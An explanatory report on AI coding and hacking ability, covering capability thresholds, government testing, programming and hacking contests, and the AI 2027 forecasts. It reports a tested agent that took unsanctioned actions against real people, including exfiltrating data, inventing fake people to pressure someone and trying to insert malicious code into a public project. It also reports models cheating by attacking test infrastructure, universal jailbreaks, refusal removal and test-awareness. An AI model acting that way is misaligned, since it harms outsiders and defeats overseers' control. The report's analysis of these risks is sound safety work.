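# Superhuman Coding and Hacking Ability in AI Systems

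## The basic ideas of coding, hacking and capability thresholds

An AI system has superhuman coding and hacking ability when it does better than human experts at writing software and at attacking or defending computer systems. Forecasters use this threshold as a starting point for dating their predictions, and AI companies promise stronger protections for any model that reaches it. Governments have asked companies to set such thresholds in advance.

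This report treats coding and hacking together for practical reasons. Banks, hospitals and power grids run on software, so a system that can break most software can do damage in all of them. AI systems are software too, so a system that writes software very well can help build its successor. Coding and hacking also draw on much the same knowledge, and so far AI models have improved at both at once.

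### What software engineers do

Writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. Engineers also decide what a program should do and how its parts will fit together, test it, review colleagues' changes, and keep it working for years while everything around it changes. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists many such tasks, including refactoring, which is rewriting working code to make it easier to understand and extend, and migration, which is moving a program to a new language or version without changing what it does. One migration between two versions of the language Scala took a year. Banks still run an enormous amount of COBOL, a language that fewer and fewer programmers know, and many put off replacing it because the old code is hard to understand and a mistake could be dangerous.

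Gu and colleagues grade coding tasks by how much of a program the change touches, how hard the reasoning is, and how much a human guides the work. A task can rate high on one of these measures and low on another, so a model can be excellent at short, very hard puzzles and still do badly at a tedious change that runs through two hundred files. Many of the popular coding tests in early 2025 were of the puzzle kind, so a high score on them does not by itself show that a model is superhuman at coding.

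Most of the claims in this field concern agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes agents in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as AI systems that complete multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An agent given a program with a failing test will open the files, make a change, run the test, read the error message and try again until the test passes. The software that gives the model its tools and returns the results is called a scaffold. A better scaffold can raise a model's score without any change to the model itself.

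### What attackers and defenders do

Offensive security workers attack computer systems, often because the owner has hired them to find weak points before a criminal does. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes an example of this work on one of AISI's test networks. The attacker starts with no passwords and has to find flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

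Defenders try to notice an intrusion, stop it and repair whatever let it happen. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its staff responded on 28 July 2026 to the actions of an AI agent they were testing. Their monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that people use to hide where traffic comes from. Within minutes the team was reviewing the activity. Within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, and they spent the following days searching the rest of the logs for anything similar.

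The *Vulnerability* entry in the CERT/CC security centre's reference guide defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy. It need not be a programming mistake. A database that its owner has left open to the internet with the factory password is vulnerable even if all its code is correct.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. In April 2026, Anthropic's security researchers reported one that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had been there for 27 years and would have let an outsider crash machines over the network. The maintainers have since fixed it.

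An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. Finding the flaw and building the exploit are separate skills, and Epoch AI, a research group, points out that an attacker needs both. The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The number of vulnerabilities found is therefore a poor measure of how many break-ins they would allow.

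A hardened target is a system that its owners have configured and maintained to resist attack. The US standards agency NIST defines hardening narrowly, as patching vulnerabilities and turning off unneeded services. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, quotes that definition in its glossary but itself counts anything that reduces the risk. One example is an up-to-date web browser, which seals each page off from the rest of the computer. There is no agreed point at which a system becomes hardened. This is a problem for thresholds that depend on the term. The 32-step network above is small and weakly defended. A later network, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so success on the first is weak evidence of success on the second.

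An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run DeepSeek's R1, for example. This matters for safety because the maker loses control of the model on release. AISI notes that basic techniques easily remove a model's trained refusals, that users can switch off any extra filters, and that the maker cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine. AISI's report, which covers models up to October 2025, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a similar lag persists, a company that locks down a dangerous ability in its own model gives the world only months to prepare before open models catch up.

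### Why the two skills overlap

Fixing a bug and finding a vulnerability both start with reading someone else's code and working out where it does something its author did not intend. Both then require a long series of small steps, most of which fail, and the programmer or hacker has to keep track of what the failures have ruled out.

Coding and hacking also produce results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a simulated attack reaches the database. This is useful for measuring models and even more useful for training them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when the check is easy to run and hard to fool. Errors in how a program handles memory are close to ideal, because existing tools can separate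 real bugs from false alarms. Carlini and colleagues reported 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were genuine.

Training a model hard for coding may also make it better at hacking, and this seems to have happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Decoder reports that AISI reached a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, seeing its hacking ability as a by-product of the same general gains.

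The rates of progress fit this too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of security task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, though two newer models then exceeded that trend. Using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over roughly the same period. A common cause would produce similar rates, but so would companies training hard for both skills at once. Anthropic's account of its own training is better evidence on this point because only Anthropic is in a position to know, although it would have been reluctant to announce the opposite.

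The overlap between coding and hacking has limits. Attackers can tolerate a much lower success rate than engineers can. The OpenBSD flaw was the most serious one found in about a thousand runs on that system, which cost under $20,000 in total. That is cheap for a security search, but payroll software that worked one time in a thousand would be worthless. Some engineering work is also hard to check automatically. Gu and colleagues observe that refactoring often aims to make code more readable or easier to maintain, which is hard to measure. And some hacking has nothing to do with code, as when the agent in AISI's July incident invented fake people to pressure a real person.

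Even so, coding and hacking ability overlap enough to constrain AI companies. Coding is among the most valuable things they sell, and if hacking ability comes with it, they can't easily advance one while holding back the other. But they can decide beforehand how much hacking ability is too much to release without further protection.

### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that is meant to trigger a decision, such as strengthening safeguards, once an AI system reaches it. Under Anthropic's definition, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reaching the prespecified level means that risk would rise meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the company therefore needs to upgrade them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had become its first model to reach the level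 it calls Critical for cybersecurity. It said it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, although people's main concern is harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this approach with two alternatives. One is to base the threshold on computing power, as the EU's AI Act does when it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Anyone can calculate that number early, but it is a very rough guide to danger.

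The other alternative is to set the threshold at a level of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm together. Older industries routinely do this. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues think this approach is more principled, but that nobody can yet make the estimates reliably. They advise using risk indirectly. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then traces the ways a model could lead to harm, works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and uses that level as the threshold.

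This seems right, but the difficulty remains, because the tracing step needs the same guesses about attackers and defenders that made direct risk estimates unreliable. The company does gain a threshold it can test a model against, set before a finished product and a launch date create pressure to move it. Vague wording can undo that benefit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one framework because most of its thresholds have no numbers attached, and because the company doesn't explain how it would measure the one precise threshold.

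### Ability, tendency and harm

Researchers call what a model can do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity. People often confuse these with each other and with how much harm results.

OpenAI's tests of Astra show that a model with greater hacking ability can be less likely to misuse it. The company gave models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the assigned task. With the production safeguards off, the older and weaker GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Capability scores alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this risk.

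Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities. One clear success shows that a model can do something, but showing that it won't requires many realistic opportunities for misbehaviour and some assurance that the model does not recognise them as tests. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that three Claude models did not sabotage safety research when given chances to do so, but that the models, when asked, could reliably tell these scenarios from ordinary work. Astra's clean record may have the same weakness, since it also comes from constructed tests.

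Harm depends on the rest of the world as well as on a model's capability and propensity. In the July incident at AISI, the agents were capable and some of their behaviour was alarming. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. The worst attempt, to slip malicious code into a public software project, failed because a human maintainer reviewed the code and rejected it. The same behaviour from the same model would have had a different outcome with a more careless maintainer.

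When a person has bad intentions, the tendency that matters is how readily the model helps. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to detect them.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Those refusals and filters make hacking ability harder to measure. Anthropic reports that when the filters on its model Fable 5 detect security work, they route it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Mythos 5 scores far higher than both. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would conclude that hacking ability had hardly improved.

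A model's underlying ability matters more because safeguards are not dependable. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's protections across a range of harmful requests, in every system covered by its trends report. According to The Decoder, its testers needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious security request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its protections, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. Thieves might also steal a model's parameters, and a company's own staff may use the model with fewer filters than the public gets. A company also can't judge how strong its safeguards need to be without knowing what the model could do without them.

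For this reason AISI asks developers to disable their security filters for its tests, and most of the hacking results in the news come from models with the filters off. An ordinary customer could get less out of the released product than these results suggest. Someone with a bigger budget may well be able to get more out of the model, because AISI limits how much text a model can process in some of its tests, only to keep scores comparable. In one experiment, a better scaffold alone raised the score by nearly 10 percentage points.

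Testing this way is also risky. In July AISI combined disabled filters with open internet access. It had judged this acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

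## What it means to be better than human experts

Whether a model is superhuman depends on what it can do, with its safeguards on or off, and also on which people it is compared with, by which measure, at which tasks and under what conditions. Writers often don't state how they chose the comparison, so two people can look at the same result and disagree about whether AI has overtaken human experts.

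### Four choices

"Human experts" could refer to the median professional programmer, the best programmer in the world, or a good team. The best programmer is far more skilled than the median one, and a good team can do things that neither could do alone, because its members divide the work and catch each other's mistakes.

"Better" can also refer to different measures. A model's work might be better than a person's, or only faster or cheaper. The model might be right more often than an expert, or its best work might surpass the expert's best. A company can also run a thousand copies of a model at once, whereas training one more human expert takes years. Some definitions combine several measures. The AI 2027 forecast, for example, requires a superhuman coder to match a company's best engineer while working 30 times as fast.

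Whether a system is better than human experts also depends on the range of tasks. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but accountants still have jobs because arithmetic is only a small part of accounting. Programming puzzles are likewise only a small part of a software engineer's job.

The conditions include the time limit, the tools and, increasingly, whether the people may use AI themselves. The Swiss university EPFL (2026) banned language models from the final of its LakeCTF hacking contest. In a 2026 contest run by the security training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams brought AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Both rules make sense, but the results can differ, because a model can easily beat unaided experts and still lose to experts who are using it. Comparing a model with unaided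 people measures it against a fairly stable standard, while comparing it with people who have the same model shows whether the people still add anything, which an employer thinking of replacing them needs to know.

### Three hard cases

If a model is slower and worse than the best security expert but costs a hundredth as much, its owner can run it a hundred times for the price of one expert review. If each run has an independent 5% chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%, a success rate few experts could promise.

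This calculation assumes that the runs fail independently. If the model fails because it lacks a necessary idea, the hundredth run will probably fail too. The owner also needs a quick way to tell the few good results from the rest. If an engineer has to spend an hour checking each one, most of the saving disappears. Low cost can make up for low quality where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of hacking. It helps far less with tasks like designing a system that other people will maintain for ten years.

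If a model solves half of all expert tasks in minutes and fails the rest, its usefulness depends heavily on whether it always fails the same tasks. If it does, and people know which ones, they can do those tasks themselves and give the model the others. When the tasks are equally long, this at most doubles the speed of the whole job, however fast the model is, because the human half still takes as long as before. If the failures are random, a project of ten tasks that must all succeed has a one in 1,024 chance of success. Yet the 50% time horizon, a common measure of coding ability, counts tasks of a given length as within a model's reach if it succeeds at half of them.

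The last model beats every individual but not an organisation. It could be a better programmer than anyone at a large software company and still produce worse software than the company, which has specialists, testers and people who talk to customers. Comparing one copy of the model with five thousand employees seems unfair, though, since its owner could run five thousand copies. Whether those copies could match the company depends on how well they cooperate. Identical copies may well share the same blind spots, which would make them worse than colleagues at reviewing each other's work.

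The table applies six possible definitions to a single copy of each model. "Open" means that the description above does not settle the matter.

| Superhuman, if that means... | Cheap, but slower and worse than the best expert | Solves half of expert tasks in minutes | Beats every individual, but no organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| better work than the median professional | Open | Open | Yes |
| better work than the best individual | No | No, over all tasks | Yes |
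| faster work than an expert's | No | Yes, on half the tasks | Open |
| cheaper work than an expert's | Yes | Open | Open |
| able to do an expert's whole job | Open | No | Yes, if it wins at the whole job |
| better work than the best organisation | No | No | No |

Each of these models is superhuman on at least one row and falls short on another. Which row matters depends on the decision. A company planning its hiring should care most about whether a model can do the whole job. A bank worried about break-ins should care a lot about cost, because attackers can tolerate many failures. A model could still threaten the bank even though the best human hackers are better than it.

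### Programming contests

Contests between AI systems and people are useful evidence because the organisers decide most of the terms of the comparison in advance. The problems are new, so a model cannot have memorised the answers, and the human opponents are trying hard to win.

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students shared one computer and had five hours to solve twelve problems. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, while the best human team solved eleven, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten in a total of 677 minutes, which would have put it second. (The total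 exceeds five hours because the ICPC adds together the time from the start of the contest to each correct solution, plus penalties for wrong attempts.) According to VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025), both systems followed ICPC rules but did not technically compete alongside the students.

People did better that year at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan for about a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers. It has an algorithm division, for problems with exact solutions, and a heuristic division, where contestants spend many hours improving their score on one open-ended problem. Heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the 2025 heuristic final after ten hours. Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes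 as Psyho, had hardly slept during three days of competitions. The model worked without human help and finished ahead of all the other finalists. It led early, fell behind, caught up and lost the lead again at the last moment, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

A year later the contest was no longer close. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions in July 2026, although the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to suit people. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score on that problem. If so, part of the AI's advantage was speed, and a much longer contest might have ended differently.

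In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with extra software that let it spend more computing power on each problem, and no internet access. The system solved problems A, B and C within about an hour. Problem D took about three hours, and E took longer.

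No human solved C or E. But the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) show that the human runner-up must have solved D, because A, B and D are the only combination without C or E that adds up to the runner-up's 4,300 points. So the runner-up solved a problem that held up the AI for hours and failed one that the AI solved easily. The AI was clearly better overall, but the problems that were hard for it were not the same as those that were hard for people. A model that succeeds at one task experts find difficult may therefore not manage everything they find easier.

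Comparisons between AI systems and people can depend heavily on the test conditions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The best human contestant scored 498.27. The researchers ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

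The human winner, Xu Qiwen, was a pupil at Nanjing Foreign Language School, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Beating the best of nearly 400 school students is impressive, but less so than beating the AtCoder finalists. The NVIDIA system also had far more computing power than Xu, using 760 high-end GPUs at its peak. For each problem, it could write up to 1,800 candidate programs and choose 50 to submit. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the system and the human contestants did not have equal resources.

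The team compressed the model to fit in more attempts, trading quality for quantity. This lowered its average single-attempt score on the previous year's problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, but made it generate text 3.7 times as fast. The extra attempts made the compressed model the better competitor. When the team later ran a simpler version of the system five times on the 2026 problems, the average was 521.72, well above Xu's score, but the lowest run scored 495.0 and would have lost.

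An AI system can win a programming contest without hundreds of GPUs. Sakana AI says its agent came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 human participants, using only $1,300 of computing. The same amount would pay for 13 hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour, so the result is clearer evidence of better work than of cheaper work.

According to Understanding AI, 2026 was probably the last year people had a realistic chance of beating the top AI models in a programming contest. That seems right for contests of this length and kind.

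### Hacking contests

Up to the middle of 2026, results in security were more mixed. In October 2025 the industrial security company Dragos gave teams 48 hours to solve puzzles about attacks on the control systems that run factories and power plants. One entrant was CAI, an AI system made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. Its makers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), report in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* that CAI was the first to reach 10,000 points, about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team. It held first place between hours seven and eight and solved its last puzzle after about 20 hours. Its makers paused it at hour 24, and it finished sixth.

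How CAI compares with human teams depends heavily on the length of the contest. After one hour it had 2,100 points, while the fastest human teams had 2,900. It would have won an eight-hour contest. At 24 hours it was tied with the eventual winner, and by 48 hours three human teams had overtaken it and two more had matched its score, before any deductions for hints.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that they held CAI back by pausing it halfway and by taking every available hint, which lost it points. Neither seems to have been much of a handicap. According to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*, hints carried no penalty on the easier puzzles and a one-point penalty on the harder ones, in a contest where the winners scored 19,899. Taking them all was surely a net advantage. CAI's makers attribute the pause partly to the remaining puzzles, which they say needed specialist knowledge or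 creative insight that the system lacked. CAI had already failed, even with human help, at a 1,000-point puzzle that only the top three teams solved. People also fetched the puzzles, submitted CAI's answers and gave it minor guidance.

Hack The Box made a more direct comparison in November 2025, when it gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams that used AI. Help Net Security reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best teams with AI worked three to four times faster than the best without it. Yet the only team to finish all 36 challenges was human-only, and it solved some that no team with AI did. The best team with AI solved 32.

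By 2026, so many competitors were using AI that it had become hard to find any who weren't. At Codegate, a large hacking contest in Seoul, an AI entrant reached the final in July and came 18th in the general division. The journalist 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that how skilfully competitors combined several AI models decided who won. If so, the AI entrant lost at least partly to people using AI.

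Results like these cannot easily show how much the AI contributes. In the 2026 Hack The Box contest, the median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours two years earlier. But the challenges, the entrants and their preparation had also changed, and Hack The Box could not separate the causes. Registered AI agents earned only 4.6% of the points, and they were most common on the strongest teams, which might have done well anyway.

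Contests also measure only the systems that enter, so these hacking contests are poor evidence that people still hack better than the best models. CAI ran mainly on a specialised model from its own maker, and all of the contests took place before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network.

### From contests to real work

Contest problems are short, with a precise definition of what counts as a solution. Psyho says AtCoder's algorithm problems take a lot of thought but are relatively easy to code. Much paid programming is the opposite. Replacing a bank's old COBOL, for example, may need no brilliant idea, but it takes months of careful work, and the bank may not know exactly what the old program is supposed to do.

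An AI system can also learn a lot from automatic scoring. At AtCoder, a computer judges each algorithm solution during the contest. In the heuristic division, it tests the final programs on fresh inputs, under the rules in *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026). On the 2025 olympiad problems, an earlier version of NVIDIA's system used the scores from each round of submissions to guide the next, and its average rose from 343.9 points after the first ten submissions per problem to 502 after fifty. Contestants may use the same feedback, so this is fair within the contest. But an employer rarely has an automatic judge that can mark fifty attempts, and may not discover that a design was bad until a year later.

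Security puzzles leave out other parts of the job. As Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observe, a contestant knows that a solution exists, while a security analyst may spend a day on an alarm with no attack behind it. A wrong guess in the Dragos contest carried no penalty, but in a real factory it might mean shutting down a healthy production line. Real attackers also change their methods when defenders respond. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the leading models were strikingly good at contest challenges, but that this success carried over less well to professional assessments.

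The wins are still important. Before 2026, someone could reasonably argue that AI would never be a first-rate programmer because it could not solve hard new problems. That argument is very difficult to defend after AtCoder, and anyone who doubts that AI can do a programmer's job now has to point to the parts of the job that are long, vague and hard to check.

Stated carefully, the AtCoder algorithm result is that in July 2026 an OpenAI system without internet access solved more short, precisely specified problems in seven hours than any of twelve leading competitive programmers working alone. The claim that "AI is now better than human programmers" leaves out the opponents, the measure, the tasks and the conditions, and no one can tell whether it is true without all four.

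## The superhuman coder and the automated coder

The best-known forecast in this field, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), does state the opponent, the measure, the tasks and the conditions. It describes month by month how AI might advance until it far surpasses people at everything. The key milestone is the superhuman coder. In the story, once a company has one, its AI codes the next generation of AI, and progress speeds up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland have since revised their dates several times through their organisation, the AI Futures Project, and have replaced the milestone with an easier one.

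### The original definition

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, including tasks in any researcher's specialty.

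Suppose a company has 200 research engineers. It must then be able to run 6,000 agents, each doing the work of 30 of its best engineers, so together the agents match 180,000 of its best engineers. Most of the 200 are not as good as the best, so the company's coding capacity would grow more than 900-fold.

Even that understates the change, because making workers faster helps more than adding workers. A job that takes the best engineer 30 days takes one agent a day, whereas 30 engineers sharing it would lose time dividing it up and waiting for each other. In a correction they added in December 2025, the forecasters treated a 30-fold gain in speed as equivalent to 900 times as many workers. With the 30 copies, that is equivalent to 27,000 workers for every engineer, or 5.4 million for this company.

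The 5% is roughly the share of their chips that the forecasters expected AI companies to use for such agents by then. A system that needed half the company's chips to produce the same output would not qualify. Because the requirement depends on a company's staff and chips, the same AI could be a superhuman coder at a company with 100 engineers and enormous data centres, but not at one with 2,000 engineers and fewer chips.

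The tasks include building experiments but not coming up with them or deciding which are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but did not require it. Six thousand agents could therefore meet the definition by building experiments well, even if the experiments were not worth running.

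### The weaker milestone

In December 2025 the forecasters made the automated coder their main coding milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, and a company that reached the milestone might well keep its engineers, since people and AI together could still do better than AI alone.

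The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasting model that came with the new milestone, uses a version of the milestone that is easier to calculate with. AI coders working alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, must get as much done as the human coders would without any AI.

If the company with 200 engineers could run 300 agents on its 5%, each as good and as fast as one of its average engineers even on the hardest jobs, it would have an automated coder. The agents could write all the company's code without its engineers, and faster than the engineers could without AI. A superhuman coder would need 20 times as many agents, each more than 30 times as fast.

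The reverse case is hard to construct. Engineers may do useful work that the superhuman coder's definition leaves out, such as suggesting experiments, but for the reverse case to hold, a company would have to value that work more than the output of 180,000 engineers.

The forecasters briefly explain that they switched to the automated coder because it has a weaker efficiency requirement. This removes some guesswork. In April 2025, Lifland allowed 6.9 months, with an 80% range from one month to four years, just to make an otherwise finished system fast and cheap enough. The December correction fixed a mistake in that reasoning and replaced the estimate with 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data.

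The switch also makes the forecasts harder to compare. With Lifland's settings, the new model's forecast was late 2030 for the automated coder and about 2032 for the superhuman coder. A headline date could therefore move about a year earlier only because the milestone had changed.

### From a benchmark to the job

In 2025, Lifland preferred to start with a benchmark and ask what a model that had mastered it would still be unable to do. The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster. People who had eight hours per task got a median score of 0.66, and the best AI system in early 2025 got about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts. Extending the trend in scores suggested that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

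They then listed the gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. Each step in the table includes the ones above it. The numbers are median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the last column comes from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What the system must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Month-long projects changing up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
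| Large codebases | Changes to over 20,000 lines, in files totalling more than 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | A vague description of the goal, and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised knowledge | The exact projects that leading AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
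| Anything else | Whatever the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These totals are only a rough guide. Each estimate has a long tail of slow outcomes, which raises the true total, but the forecasters also expected AI to speed up its own development, which brings the date closer.

A good score on RE-Bench is weak evidence of skill with large codebases, since a typical solution changes about 250 lines. Lifland thought a system that could complete month-long projects would already have most of the skills needed for bigger programs. FutureSearch was less sure, partly because a system might have to understand a million lines of code to make the right change, and training material on that scale could be hard to produce.

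The forecasters disagreed most about missing feedback. On RE-Bench an agent can ask for its score at any time, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Some of the AI agents' success came from adjusting numbers until the score went up. Jurkovic compared models' results on tidy and messy tasks and found that performance on messy tasks lagged by 7 to 15 months. FutureSearch added that a real project may have dozens of people whose wishes conflict and change.

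All three thought AI systems would quickly learn to handle parallel projects and specialised knowledge. A system that can manage huge programs has most of what it needs to work on several at once, and a company can train a model further on its own projects.

The evidence for these estimates is uneven. The forecasters had data on how fast task lengths were growing and prices were falling, but much less on the other gaps, and no benchmark could show when a system had crossed them. FutureSearch's estimate for the missing-feedback gap was six times as long as Jurkovic's, and in 2025 nobody could have shown either estimate to be wrong.

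### The 2025 forecasts

The next table gives the dates by which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought each milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. Rows marked "model only" show the calculation's results with Lifland's settings, before any adjustment for things it left out. In these rows, the earlier date comes from extending the trend in time horizons, and the later one from the list of gaps.

| Published | Milestone | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
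|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, model only | Superhuman coder | August 2027 or December 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2028 |
| May 2025, model only | Superhuman coder | February 2029 or March 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | November 2027 |
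| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Neither of them had a median of 2027 in April 2025, despite the scenario's title. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year, but the milestone will probably come in another year.

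The scenario's date did not come from the forecasting model either. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time the forecast was ready, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the Guardian and other newspapers later compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

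The first revision, in May 2025, moved the model's forecasts more than a year later without any new evidence about AI. It followed suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The most important change was to allow for diminishing returns, since each improvement in AI software tends to be harder to find than the last. That change alone moved the forecast from the time-horizon method 13 months later and the forecast from the method based on gaps 8 months later.

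### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a much harsher review of the model, arguing that it had little support in theory or data. Most of the review concerned the time-horizon method.

Lifland and Jurkovic began with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and expected the horizon to double every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Reaching that would take a little over 16 doublings, or 73 months.

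But the forecasters also gave a 40% to 45% chance to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time in months for *n* doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) / 0.1

and the same 16 or so doublings take only 37 months. So the choice of curve alone changes the answer by three years, before any allowance for cost or for AI's help with research.

Titotal pointed out that this formula can never give more than 45 months, however many doublings are necessary, because the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then. It would predict a superhuman coder within that time even if today's models could manage only a nanosecond of work, or if the milestone required a time horizon of a trillion years. When someone ran the whole model with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second, the median forecast was still 2035.

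The faster curve was based on little data. Time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and early 2025, compared with every 7 months since 2019, but the recent figure depended on few models. Titotal drew several curves that fitted the same points but gave very different forecasts. The original model also included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although the result was very sensitive to it.

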